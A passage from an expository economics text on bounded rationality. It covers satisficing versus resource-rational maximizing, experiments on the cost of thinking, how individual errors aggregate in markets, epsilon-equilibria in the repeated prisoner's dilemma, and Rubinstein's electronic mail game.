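Simon was willing to use maximization as a procedure. He and his colleagues devised a rule for setting a factory's level of production, and to make the calculation manageable they assumed that costs were a quadratic function. They thought a quadratic function was close enough to many real cost functions for the best decision in the model to be a good decision in the factory. Simon was relying here on the continuity of approximation, but he said that anyone using the rule must justify the quadratic assumption in each individual case.

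### Maximizing with the costs of thinking included

Other economists kept maximization and added the costs that Simon had pointed out. In George Stigler's influential 1961 paper on the economics of information, for example, the buyer of a second-hand car keeps searching until the expected gain from searching further no longer exceeds the cost. We found the house seller's standard of 80 in the same way. Simon complained in his Nobel lecture that Stigler had poured the theory of search "back into the old bottle of classical utility maximization". But Simon had partly done the same in the appendix to his 1955 paper, which proves that the best acceptance price equals the expected value of rejecting the offer and continuing.

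A seller who calculates that 80 is the best minimum offer to accept behaves exactly like a satisficer whose aspiration level happens to be 80. Both take the first offer of at least 80, so an observer could not tell them apart from a single sale.

Stigler's costs were those of finding information. Psychologists have since added the costs of thinking about it. In resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, bounded rationality is not a departure from optimality but "optimality under constraints", as *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) puts it. The analyst writes the cost of cognitive resources into the agent's utility function, according to the account in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026). If a method of deciding, m, leads to choices with an expected utility of U(m) and costs C(m) in time and effort, the best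 method is the one with the highest

U(m) − C(m)

The same idea applies to single steps of thought. The value of a computation is how much it is expected to improve the decision, minus whatever is lost by carrying it out.

Suppose our seller has a standard of 70, and finding a better one would take time worth 3 to her. A better standard would gain her at most 1.7, so keeping the one she has is resource-rational, although it falls short of Stigler's ideal.

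Resource-rational analysis can therefore bring people closer to the ideal by changing the ideal. The disagreement with Simon is still partly factual, because he thought that people's approximations "may not be the best" even among those simple enough for them to use. If he was right, people fall short of the new ideal too.

### The regress

Simon objected that a person who can't solve the original problem is unlikely to solve this harder one. To decide whether finding a better standard is worth the trouble, the seller has to estimate how much she would gain from it. That depends on how likely the various offers are, which she didn't know in the first place. Simon said that such theories "magnify and multiply" the calculations people face. He had already argued in 1955 that people generally don't know what it costs to discover new alternatives, and that simpler models of choice are useful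 for this reason.

Deciding how long to think also threatens to start an infinite regress, because that decision takes thought, and so does deciding how long to think about it. A seller would never sell her house if she had to find the best answer at every level before moving to the one below.

Defenders of resource-rational analysis can reply that the theorist does the calculation, not the agent. The theorist assesses how well the agent's method of thinking trades off the quality of its decisions against the time and effort that deliberation takes. The agent may have acquired the method through evolution, upbringing or trial and error, without ever comparing it with others. This stops the regress because the agent doesn't have to calculate which method is best, just as Friedman's leaves grow where there is light without calculating where it is. But the theorist then needs evidence that people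 do end up with good methods.

There is some evidence that people choose the best decision strategy available, taking into account the time and effort each one requires. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (2026) cites decades of research showing that people use many strategies and tend to choose ones that suit the problem. For example, they tend to concentrate on a few features of the options when those few are enough to identify the best one. This support is only partial, because a strategy can suit a problem even if another would be better once time and effort are counted.

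Another reply is that the regress need not go far because there is soon little left to gain. The seller with a standard of 70 can gain at most 1.7 from thinking further about it. But she can't know that without knowing the distribution of offers. If she doesn't know it, she has to use a guess or a habit to decide when to stop thinking, and at that level she is satisficing.

Simon faces a version of the same problem. Heukelom (2007), in *What Simon Says*, considers it a valid criticism that explaining behavior by rules of thumb only raises the question of how people develop their rules and choose among them. The criticism is less serious for Simon because he never claimed that people's rules are the best ones. He can end the explanation by observing which rule someone has learned. But he can't predict which rule she will use in an unfamiliar situation, whereas resource-rational analysis at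 least offers a prediction.

Simon conceded in 1976 that we can always describe satisficing as optimizing by adding a cost of computation. He thought the important difference would remain, because the task would still be to devise a workable way of making a reasonable choice rather than to describe the best one.

### Testing the two views

The two views make different predictions about what happens when costs change. Suppose that waiting for an offer costs our seller 8 instead of 2. The best standard falls from 80 to 60, and the average wait falls from 5 offers to 2.5. A satisficer who has always used a standard of 80 has no immediate reason to change it, so she will wait as long as before, though she may lower it after some disappointments.

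Several recent experiments have found that people respond to such costs. In *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making* (2025), people watched evidence arrive gradually and chose when to decide. They required less evidence as time passed, and this requirement fell faster when time was more costly. The decline approximated the best stopping policy, although its exact form differed from person to person. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) found in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* that chess players spend longer on positions where further thought is more useful.

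People can adjust their behaviour in the right direction and still fall well short of the optimum. In *Ageing is associated with exaggerated overstaying in foraging behaviour* (2025), participants collected a reward that arrived more and more slowly, and had to decide when to move on. The optimal stay ranged from about 2 to 7.5 seconds, depending on the starting rate and how quickly it fell. Participants generally stayed longer when the optimal stay was longer, but most stayed too long, which substantially reduced their rewards.

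People can also use simple reasoning because a task is easy, rather than because they are incapable of more. *Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) describes three experiments in which people judged which colour was most common in an array of circles. When the task was easy, the model that best fitted their answers was one in which they kept only a summary of what they had seen. As the task came to require more information, models with richer representations fitted better. The paper attributes the simple representations to a resource-rational strategy. But a satisficer who looks for more information only when a simple method stops working might behave in much the same way.

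In the largest test of satisficing against maximizing, Salant and Spenkuch (2026, *Complexity and Satisficing*) used chess endgames with up to six pieces. Computers have solved these endgames completely, so every move is known to be winning, drawing or losing. They treated a move as more complex if it led to a longer forced win or left the opponent with more replies. In an experiment, nearly 4,000 chess players made more mistakes when judging the more complex moves.

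The test depends on what happens to the other winning moves when one becomes harder to judge. Suppose a player has three winning moves, each worth 10, and will settle for any move that seems worth at least 7. If she judges all three correctly, she plays each a third of the time. Now suppose one becomes so complicated that it is equally likely to seem worth 4 or 16.

- **A maximizer** considers all three and plays the complicated move whenever it seems to be worth 16. She therefore plays it half the time, and each of the others a quarter of the time.
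- **A satisficer** considers the moves in random order and plays the complicated one only if it comes up first and seems to be worth 16. She therefore plays it one time in six, and each of the others five times in twelve.

So the satisficer plays the other winning moves more often than before, while the maximizer plays them less often. Salant and Spenkuch examined about 227 million choices by nearly 250,000 experienced players on Lichess, and found that greater complexity in one winning move made players more likely to choose the others, even in games with long time limits. Among players with at least 1,000 recorded choices, they statistically rejected maximization for more than 80 percent.

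The maximizers in this test judge all the moves they are considering, with some error, and choose the one that looks best. The result is strong evidence against that model, but not against resource-rational analysis in general, because stopping at the first move that seems to win may be an excellent use of a player's time.

Threshold rules also did well in *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks* (2026). Participants chose repeatedly among options whose chances of paying out changed over time. Threshold models, in which participants compared their current option with a threshold, fitted their choices better than models in which they compared the options with each other, even when comparing the options would have paid more. The threshold models also explained why some participants never switched, which the usual models could hardly account for.

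A defender of resource-rational analysis could answer that comparing options takes more effort than using a threshold, so the threshold may still be best once we subtract a penalty for effort. That may be true, but almost any behaviour can count as optimal if the theorist can choose the penalty after seeing the data. A fair test needs a penalty that the researcher has fixed or measured beforehand.

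Hey and colleagues (2017) ran roughly this kind of experiment to test a theory in which people facing a cost of deliberation decide whether to optimize, satisfice or choose without deliberating. The theory's predictions about how people satisfice held up better than its predictions about when they do. This is a problem for the view that people maximize after allowing for the cost of thinking, since under that view they must know when to stop looking for the best option.

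## Small departures from rationality in markets

Simon's statement Z, about prices and quantities, might be nearly true even if few people in the market maximize anything. Fehr and Tyran (2007), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, point out that experimental markets for standardized, riskless goods usually settle quickly at the competitive price, although many people violate the assumptions of rational choice when they decide alone. An economist who wants to predict prices may therefore be able to ignore individual errors, depending on what the errors have in common, what they cost, and how other people in the market respond to them.

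### Why errors might wash out

One reason for optimism is that random mistakes tend to cancel. Suppose 100 bakers each miss their best output by about 10 percent, some baking too much and others too little, independently of one another. Their total output will typically be off by only about 1 percent, because the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people. But if half the variance in each baker's error comes from something they share, such as a wrong newspaper forecast, total output will typically be off by about 7 percent, and adding more bakers would hardly reduce that.

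Mistakes often have a shared cause. People who are unsure of an answer tend to start from some conspicuous number and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. In one experiment that Fehr and Tyran describe, people first said whether they would pay more or less for a product than the last two digits of their social security number. Those with higher digits then named higher prices. Their anchors differed, but in a market the most conspicuous number is usually the old price, which is the same for everyone, so the errors from anchoring on it are all in the same direction.

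People also learn from their mistakes, provided they can see what they lose by them. Raising the stakes doesn't always help. Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed experiments on the effect of incentives, including some in which people could earn three months' income in under two hours. According to Fehr and Tyran's summary, higher stakes often made behaviour less variable without changing the average. They tended to improve performance in tasks that depend more on effort than on skill.

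Even if people's errors don't cancel out and people don't learn from them, competition may still remove those who choose badly. In 1950, the economist Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, although only one road had petrol stations. An economist who knew which road had them could predict where the travellers would soon be, even though none of them had chosen that road for a good reason. Friedman made a similar argument about firms in his essay.

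Selection of this kind favours whoever does better than their existing rivals, even though the winners may not do very well. It also takes time. If the petrol stations moved to a different road every day, yesterday's survivors would be no better placed than anyone else. And it applies mainly to firms, since a household that saves too little doesn't go out of business.

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, removed learning and motivation from an experimental market by replacing the human traders with computer programs that made random bids and offers. The market was a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both call out prices and a trade takes place when a bid meets an offer. Under a budget constraint, no buyer could pay more than the good was worth to it, and no seller could accept less than its cost. This constraint was enough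 to bring allocative efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieve, close to 100 percent.

A small example shows why random traders can do so well. Suppose four buyers value a loaf at $10, $8, $6 and $4, and four bakers can each make one loaf, at costs of $1, $3, $5 and $7. The largest possible total gain is $15, when the three buyers who value a loaf most buy from the three bakers with the lowest costs. If the traders obey the budget constraint and keep trading until no profitable trade is left, the smallest possible total gain is $12. This happens when all four bakers sell, because including the fourth buyer and baker adds $4 of value but $7 of cost.

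So much of the result comes from the budget constraint, which rules out the most expensive mistakes. A market can sometimes enforce such a constraint, but a real buyer can usually pay more for something than it is worth to her. The constraint is also less useful when people buy to resell, because what a share is worth to a speculator depends on what she thinks others will pay for it.

High efficiency doesn't guarantee accurate predictions of prices either. In the example, the competitive price is between $5 and $6, but the buyer who values a loaf at $10 could buy one from the baker willing to sell for $1 at any price from $1 to $10, and their combined gain would be the same. A market can achieve nearly the maximum gain while much else about it differs from the theory, just as a baker can have only a small shortfall even though she puts her stall in the wrong place.

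### Small losses and large changes in employment

In 1985, George Akerlof and Janet Yellen described an economy in which firms' mistakes cost them almost nothing but have a large effect on employment. They were arguing against the New Classical economists, who held that a fully foreseen change in the money supply would change all prices and wages in proportion and leave output and employment unchanged. Akerlof explains the argument in his Nobel lecture, *Behavioral Macroeconomics and Macroeconomic Behavior* (2001).

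Each firm in the model sells a slightly different product, so it can charge a little more than its rivals without losing all its customers. It also pays an efficiency wage, which is more than it needs to pay to attract workers, because better-paid workers put in more effort. When the money supply changes, some firms reset their prices and wages to maximize profit, while the rest keep the old ones.

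Suppose half of the firms keep their old prices and wages. Suppose also that a firm faces a demand elasticity of 3 when it alone changes its price, and that 1 percent more labour yields about 0.5 percent more output. If the money supply grows by 1 percent, the model then gives roughly these results:

| Change | Firms that adjust | Firms that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Price | +0.4% | 0 |
| Sales | +0.2% | +1.4% |
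| Employment | +0.4% | +3.0% |

The average price rises by only 0.2 percent, so people can buy about 0.8 percent more with their money. The firms that kept their old prices get most of the extra business because they are now relatively cheap. Average employment rises by 1.7 percent, whereas it would not have changed if every firm had adjusted its price.

An increase of about 2.9 percent in the money supply is therefore enough to raise employment by 5 percent. The firms that didn't adjust their prices are then charging about 1.16 percent less than would be best for them. With these elasticities, a small pricing error reduces a firm's profit by a fraction equal to about six times the square of the error. The loss here is about 6 × 0.0116², or 0.08 percent of profit, which matches the 0.080 percent in Akerlof and Yellen's table.

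Economists call the firms' loss second-order, because it grows with the square of the shock, and the change in employment first-order, because it grows in proportion to the shock. In Akerlof's example, the money supply changes by 5 percent, or 0.05, and the square of that is only 0.0025. The envelope theorem explains why the loss is small, as it did for the baker who ignored a higher price. The theorem doesn't apply to employment, because nobody chose the level of employment to maximize anything.

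This weakens the arguments from learning and selection. In the example, the manager of a firm that didn't adjust sees its profit rise by about 1.2 percent after allowing for inflation, because demand has grown. To learn from the mistake, she would have to notice that profit could have risen by another 0.08 percent. Competition won't remove her firm soon either. Suppose firms reinvest all their profits, and a firm with the right prices earns 10 percent a year on its capital. A rival that started at the same size but made this mistake every year would earn 9.992 percent, and it would take more than 9,000 years for the first firm to become twice as large as the rival.

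The argument requires imperfect competition. A perfect competitor that charges slightly more than the market price sells nothing, so its profit curve isn't flat at the top. Even under imperfect competition, a firm that charged 1.16 percent too little would lose about a sixth of its profit if the elasticity of demand in the example were 30 instead of 3. In the labour market, efficiency wages limit the loss from a small error. A firm that had to pay the going wage to get any workers would lose them all if it paid slightly less, but a firm that already pays more than that would lose only a little effort.

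The largest loss in Akerlof and Yellen's table is 5.05 percent, more than 60 times the loss in the first example. Their model gives a loss of about this size if, for example, demand has an elasticity of 100, 1 percent more labour yields 0.75 percent more output, only a quarter of firms fail to adjust, and employment rises by 10 percent. The firms that fail to adjust then have to hire nearly all the extra workers. Few managers would overlook a loss of 5 percent of profit, so the argument is much stronger for some markets than for others.

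It is also stronger for small shocks than for large ones. In later work with William Dickens and George Perry, Akerlof suggested that many people ignore very low inflation, but that more of them take it into account as it rises and ignoring it becomes more expensive. Similarly, in the survey by Andre and colleagues, some households abandoned their simple rules when a windfall was large enough.

Good evidence shows that wages are slow to adjust. Akerlof cites Canadian union agreements without cost-of-living clauses from 1992 to 1994, when unemployment averaged 11 percent and inflation 1.2 percent. Of these agreements, 47 percent froze wages in the first year and only 5.7 percent cut them. But the employers weren't necessarily making mistakes, since they may have had good reason to think pay cuts would damage morale. Gregory Mankiw also showed that firms will keep their old prices if changing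 them has a small fixed cost, such as the cost of printing new menus. The effect on output can then be much larger than that cost, even though every firm is maximizing its profit.

### How other people respond to an error

In Akerlof and Yellen's example, half the firms mistakenly kept their prices fixed when the money supply grew by 1 percent. The other half maximized profit, but they raised their prices by only 0.4 percent because they didn't want to charge much more than the firms that hadn't adjusted.

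John Haltiwanger and Michael Waldman studied this kind of response more generally in papers from 1985 and 1989. Actions are strategic complements if more of one person's action gives others a reason to do more of theirs, as when a shop can raise its prices because its rivals have raised theirs, and strategic substitutes if it gives others a reason to do less, as when a baker bakes less because her rivals are baking more. Haltiwanger and Waldman showed that people with mistaken expectations have a disproportionately large effect on the market when actions are complements and a disproportionately small effect when they are substitutes.

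A simple version of the argument needs only one equation. Suppose that the equilibrium price has fallen, and measure prices so that the new equilibrium is 0 and the old one is 1. A share s of sellers keep charging the old price. The others correctly foresee the average price, A, and respond by charging bA. The number b is positive for complements and negative for substitutes. The average price is then

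A = s + (1 − s)bA, and so A = s/(1 − (1 − s)b)

| Share of sellers who keep the old price | Complements (b = 0.8) | No response (b = 0) | Substitutes (b = −0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

If a fifth of the sellers keep the old price and prices are complements, the average price moves less than halfway to its new equilibrium, even though the other four-fifths are perfectly rational. If prices are substitutes, it moves almost 90 percent of the way.

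Simon's principle holds here in the sense of continuity, because A approaches 0 as the share of mistaken sellers does, as long as b is less than 1. With complements, A is also at most s/(1 − b). An economist who knows b can therefore work out what share of sellers can be mistaken before the error in the average price becomes too large for her purposes. If she wants the average price to be within 0.05 of its equilibrium, at most about 1 percent of sellers can be mistaken when b is 0.8, but almost 9 percent can be when b is −0.8. The acceptable share approaches 0 as b approaches 1.

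The outputs of Cournot's bakers are substitutes, because each baker's best output falls as the others bake more. With nine bakers the price was $2. Suppose one of them carelessly bakes 90 percent too much. If the others baked their usual amount, the price would fall to $1.10. But if they foresee her mistake, each of the other eight bakes about 10 percent less, and the price falls only to $1.90.

### Fehr and Tyran's experiments

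In *Does Money Illusion Matter?* (2001), Fehr and Tyran tested whether small individual errors could have large effects when prices are complements. The error was money illusion, which includes treating more money as more real income even though prices have changed.

In Fehr and Tyran's experiment (2000 working paper), people played in groups of four and each chose a price from 1 to 30 in each of 40 periods. Each player's best price rose with the average price of the other three. After 20 periods, the experimenters cut the money supply by two thirds, from 42 to 14, which lowered the equilibrium average price from 18 to 6. They gave everyone new payoff tables before the next choice. Everyone knew about the change and could alter their price at no cost, so fully rational players who trusted one another to be rational would have moved to the new equilibrium at once.

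Some groups had tables that showed their real payoffs. Others had tables that showed nominal payoffs, which were the real payoffs multiplied by the average price the other players set, so these players had to divide by that average to find out what they would really earn. In two further versions of the experiment, one with each kind of table, each person played against three computers and knew in advance how the computers would respond to every price. Those players' errors could not come from wrong guesses about what others would do.

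Fehr and Tyran found that money illusion had rather small effects on people playing against computers. When people played against one another, prices adjusted to a cut in the money supply much more slowly if payoffs were shown in nominal rather than real terms. Players expected the others to keep their prices high, which gave them a reason to do the same. When the experimenters increased the money supply, prices adjusted with little delay. Nominal payoffs then rise along with prices, so money illusion doesn't make people reluctant to raise prices.

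Petersen and Winn (2014), in *Does Money Illusion Matter?*, built on this design but disputed the explanation. They found no evidence that people preferred a high nominal payoff to a high real one. Their participants used high nominal payoffs only as a shortcut for choosing among prices that gave the best real payoffs. Petersen and Winn attributed most of the delay to the difficulty of the task and concluded that money illusion had only a second-order effect.

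Part of this disagreement is about what "money illusion" means. Fehr and Tyran used the term whenever people decide differently because the same situation is presented in nominal instead of real terms, and a shortcut based on nominal payoffs could fit that definition. But if the task was simply hard, the experiment is weaker evidence about money illusion outside the laboratory. The disagreement matters less for Haltiwanger and Waldman's argument, which doesn't depend on why some people fail to adjust.

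*Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction* (Fehr and Tyran 2008) describes a later experiment that compared complements with substitutes directly. The figures given here are from the 2007 working paper. Seventy-six students in Zurich again played in groups of four, with nominal payoff tables. After 15 periods the experimenters halved the money supply, which lowered the equilibrium average price from 25 to 12.5, and the students then played another 15 periods. The two versions had the same equilibrium, and missing one's best price by a given amount reduced a player's payoff equally in both. They differed only in whether players should raise or lower their own prices when the others raised theirs.

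| After the money supply was halved | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Average price in the first period, relative to equilibrium | 6.6 above | 1.2 below |
| Average expected price in the first period, relative to equilibrium | 8.0 above | 0.9 above |
| Players choosing exactly the equilibrium price in the first two periods | 23% | 67% |
| Periods in which the average price differed significantly from equilibrium | 8 | 0 |

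Players in both versions chose prices close to the best response to what they expected, but their expectations differed between the versions. With complements, the average price took about twelve periods to fully reach the new equilibrium.

Fehr and Tyran also ran both versions with real payoff tables, which should rule out money illusion. With complements, prices were still significantly too high for four periods, which suggests that players were anchored on the old price. With substitutes, prices were never significantly off. Some groups then started again at the same equilibrium, but with nominal tables. Although these players had been at the equilibrium for at least ten periods, those with complements now expected prices 4.6 units above it. This is fairly direct evidence that the tables caused the change, although only four groups were in that condition, and nominal tables are also harder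 to use.

The two versions differed by more than Haltiwanger and Waldman's argument would predict. They take the share of irrational people as given and examine how much effect those people have. In Fehr and Tyran's simulations of the experiment, one player per group who expected last period's price to continue was enough to reproduce the results for substitutes. To reproduce the results for complements, Fehr and Tyran had to assume that all four players had such expectations and start from the prices that players actually chose in the first period. By their measure, 49 percent of players had rational expectations with substitutes, but only 26 percent did with complements.

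They think this is because expecting the old price to continue is a more obvious mistake with substitutes. If everyone expects high prices, everyone charges a fairly high price when prices are complements, so the expectation seems nearly right. When prices are substitutes, everyone charges a very low price and the expectation is badly wrong. In one of their calculations, a player who expected the old price was wrong by 2 units with complements and by 17 with substitutes. Complements therefore make errors more damaging to the market and harder for the people making them to notice.

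### When market predictions tolerate individual error

These results suggest that a prediction about a market is likely to hold despite small individual errors if the errors are independent, if they cost people enough to notice, or if other people gain by offsetting them. The prediction may well fail if many people make the same mistake, it costs each of them little, and everyone else gains by going along with it. All three of these last conditions can hold when prices adjust to a change in the money supply, but few of them hold in a double auction for loaves.

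Fehr and Tyran's experiments test only part of this rule. Fehr and Tyran made it expensive to miss one's best price so that players would try hard to predict the others' choices. Prices still adjusted slowly with complements. This is good evidence that complements can make errors persist even when the errors are expensive, but it doesn't test Akerlof and Yellen's claim that firms ignore losses as small as 0.08 percent of profit.

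Substitutes also help only if some people look ahead. In Fehr and Tyran's simulations, when all four players expected last period's price to continue, prices took about twelve periods to settle with either complements or substitutes. They fell gradually towards the equilibrium with complements and alternated above and below it with substitutes. In the equation above, if everyone expects last period's price, each period's error is b times the one before, so it shrinks equally fast whether b is 0.8 or −0.8. If b were −1.2, the swings would grow. When one of the four players was replaced with a rational one, the price reached equilibrium in the third period with substitutes, but only in the eleventh with complements.

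To apply the rule, an economist also has to find out whether actions are complements, and a market's technology and demand may not be enough to show it. In Fehr and Tyran's pilot experiments, players could all earn more by jointly keeping prices above the equilibrium. They tried hard to do this after the money supply fell, which greatly slowed the adjustment. Many people are willing to cooperate if others do, and this makes their actions complements even where the payoff table doesn't. Fehr and Tyran changed the payoffs to remove the temptation to keep prices high, but an economist studying a real industry can't do that.

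## Small departures from rationality in games

Someone who decides alone and has a small shortfall gets nearly as much utility as a maximizer would, whatever choices she makes. This isn't guaranteed in a game, where each person's result depends on the others' choices. A player's shortfall in a game is how much less she gets than she could have, given what the other players do. If they act very differently from exact maximizers, her payoff may be far from the one the theory predicts, even though she could hardly improve it by changing only her own choices.

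### Exact and approximate equilibrium

A strategy is a complete plan for playing a game, including how to respond to whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody could gain by changing only her own. In the equilibrium of Cournot's model, for example, each baker produces the amount that earns her the most given what the others produce. In an approximate equilibrium, nobody could gain more than some small amount, ε, this way.

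Economists usually study approximate equilibria because players may not bother to avoid small losses. *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2003) gives another reason, that the economist may have the payoffs slightly wrong. Any Nash equilibrium of the real game is an approximate equilibrium of a model with nearly the same payoffs. An economist who considers all the approximate equilibria of her model will therefore not overlook what exact maximizers might do in the real game, though she may have to consider a great many equilibria.

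### A hundred rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two bakers, Ruth and Carl, have shops on the same street. Each day, each baker either keeps prices high (cooperates) or undercuts the other (defects). If both cooperate, they earn 3 each, and if both defect, they earn 1 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each baker earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

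Suppose two players play 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, and both know the number of rounds. If they are exact maximizers, and each knows that the other is, knows that the other knows it, and so on, they will defect in every round. In round 100 there are no later rounds to influence, so both defect. Since nothing they do in round 99 can change that, both defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning applies to round 98 and so on back to the first round. Each earns 1 per round.

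Now suppose each plans to cooperate until the other defects, and to defect from then on. If Ruth defects in round 100, she earns 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. If she defects in round 99, she gains 2 but then loses 2 in round 100, when Carl defects in response. Defecting any earlier leaves her worse off than cooperating throughout. She can therefore gain at most 2 by changing her strategy, or 0.02 per round. If both bakers are willing to forgo a gain that small, they can cooperate in all 100 rounds and earn an average of 3.

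Roy Radner made this argument about firms in Cournot's model in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980). His firms settle for getting close to their best responses, and in a long-lived industry this lets them behave like a cartel.

Ruth and Carl's tolerance allows them to cooperate but doesn't require it. Constant defection is still an equilibrium, and so is cooperating for the first 40 rounds and then defecting, if they will overlook a gain of 2. Average payoffs of 1, 1.8 and 3 are all consistent with the same tiny tolerance. An economist who knows only that the bakers are nearly rational therefore can't make the definite prediction that exact rationality allowed.

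### When the last round arrives

The average loss of 0.02 per round is small only because it spreads a single loss over 100 rounds. Each baker loses nothing in the first 99 rounds and then gives up 2 out of a possible 5 in the last one.

Mailath and his co-authors make this objection about players who care less about the future than the present. If Ruth values each round 5 percent less than the one before, a gain of 2 in round 100, the last round, is worth only about 0.012 to her in round 1. Judged from round 1, her plan to cooperate in the last round and forgo that gain is almost optimal. But when round 100 comes, the gain is worth the full 2, and she has no obvious reason to forgo it.

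Mailath and colleagues therefore propose judging each choice by what it is worth when the player makes it. The standard prediction then holds again, however long the game is, provided the bakers don't choose at random and never accept a loss of 1 or more, counted from the current round onwards. A baker who cooperates in the last round loses at least 1 whatever the other does, so both defect, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, back to the first, as before.

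Radner had also considered players who judge each choice when they make it, by how it affects their average payoff over the rest of the game. Suppose the bakers overlook gains of up to 0.1 per remaining round. They can then cooperate for 81 rounds and defect for the last 19, because defecting one round earlier would gain only 2, or 0.1 per round with 20 rounds remaining. They would earn an average of 2.62 per round.

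The right standard depends on why people overlook losses. Someone who thinks $2 is too little to matter will ignore it in the last round too, but someone who compares a loss with what is still at stake will pay more attention to it as the end approaches.

### A small chance of an unusual opponent

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) obtained cooperation without letting maximizers overlook even small losses. They assumed instead that one player is slightly unsure what kind of opponent he has. Suppose Carl thinks there is a 1 percent chance that Ruth can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying Carl's previous move. Otherwise, she is an exact maximizer, as he is.

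With 100 rounds to go, Carl could cooperate until Ruth first defects and then defect for the rest of the game. If Ruth plays tit-for-tat, he earns 2 more per round than a baseline of 1 per round, or 200 more in total. If she is a maximizer, the worst she can do is defect at once, which leaves him 1 below the baseline. His expected gain is at least 0.01 × 200 − 0.99 × 1, or about 1. Trying to cooperate is therefore better than constant defection, even though he is 99 percent sure that Ruth is a maximizer.

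If Ruth is a maximizer and defects while Carl is cooperating, she reveals that she is one, and both then defect until the end. She gains 2 at once but may lose 2 in every later round, so she does better by imitating tit-for-tat while many rounds remain. Her imitation gives Carl a further reason to cooperate.

Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on the probability of tit-for-tat but not on the length of the game. They also analyzed the equilibria for which no other equilibrium is better for both players. If p is the probability of tit-for-tat, their formula implies that in these equilibria Ruth and Carl cooperate whenever more than 3 + 6/p rounds remain. When p is 1 percent, this is 603 rounds, so in a game of 10,000 rounds they would cooperate for at least the first 9,397.

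The formula guarantees nothing for a game of 100 rounds, but its limits are loose, as Kreps and his co-authors acknowledge. In their example, which has slightly different payoffs, the formula allows defection in the last ten rounds even if a player is certain to face tit-for-tat, when in fact that player would defect only in the last round.

The kind of doubt also matters. Suppose Carl thinks instead that Ruth may be a maximizer who enjoys mutual cooperation so much that she wouldn't want to exploit it. If Ruth has no such doubt about Carl, both still defect in every round. If each has this doubt about the other, they may cooperate until the last few rounds, but they may also defect throughout. An economist who knows that the assumption of rationality is 99 percent accurate therefore also needs to know what kind of departure makes up the other 1 percent.

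### What people do

In January 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a dilemma of this kind 100 times for pennies. The players were Armen Alchian, the economist who later imagined the travellers leaving Chicago, and the mathematician John Williams. Exactly rational players would have defected in every round, but Alchian and Williams both defected in only 14. They both cooperated in 60 rounds. Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78. This was only one pair of players, and their payoffs were not symmetrical, but the result was typical. Later experimenters have repeatedly found that many people cooperate early in a finite game, and that cooperation declines towards the end without disappearing.

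The decline counts against the simplest version of the tolerance story, in which people ignore a loss of 2 whenever it comes. It fits Radner's other version, in which they compare the loss with the rounds that remain, and it also fits the theory of Kreps and his co-authors. Andreoni and Miller tested that theory directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and concluded that it predicted play well. The theory also has some independent support, because a significant proportion of people cooperate even in a dilemma they play only once, which would make Carl's belief that Ruth might be unusual quite reasonable.

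Competition between strategies may eventually eliminate cooperation, but slowly. In evolutionary simulations, strategies that earn more become more common. The best-known simulation, by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, favoured cooperation. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, attributed this result to Axelrod's restriction of the available strategies, which meant that constant defection was no longer an equilibrium. In new simulations without this restriction, defectors eventually eliminated cooperation, but partial cooperation could flourish for long periods first. The standard prediction can therefore be correct about a population's final state but wrong for a long time before the population reaches it.

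### The electronic mail game

Ruth and Carl might cooperate even if both are maximizers and each knows that the other is. Kreps and his co-authors describe a case in which Carl knows that Ruth doesn't play tit-for-tat, but Ruth isn't sure that he knows. She imitates tit-for-tat, hoping to deceive him, and he pretends to be deceived because he profits from it too. They lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that players can also cooperate if the number of rounds is very slightly short of being common knowledge.

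A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that people with many of these levels of knowledge may behave as if they had none.

A version with the two bakers shows why. A street fair may take place on Saturday. If it does and both bakers go, each earns 2. A baker who goes alone, or goes when there is no fair, loses 4. A baker who stays home earns nothing. Going is therefore worthwhile only if a baker is at least two-thirds sure that the fair is on and the other baker will come.

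Only Ruth finds out whether the fair is on. If it is, her computer automatically sends Carl a message, his computer automatically confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message goes astray. This happens to one message in 100. As in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, suppose that the state in which the messages start has a probability of 49 percent. If there is no fair, Ruth stays at home. The rest follows step by step:

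1. If Carl receives nothing, either there is no fair, which has a probability of 51 percent, or the first message went astray, which has a probability of 0.49 percent. The chance that the fair is on is less than 1 percent, so he stays at home.
2. If Ruth sends a message and gets no reply, either her message or Carl's reply went astray. The first is slightly more likely, because Carl can reply only if her message arrives. She is therefore less than half sure that he received it, and if he didn't, he is staying at home. So she stays at home too.
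3. If Carl receives one message but no answer to his reply, either his reply or Ruth's answer went astray. Again the first is slightly more likely, and in that case Ruth is in the position described in step 2. He stays at home.

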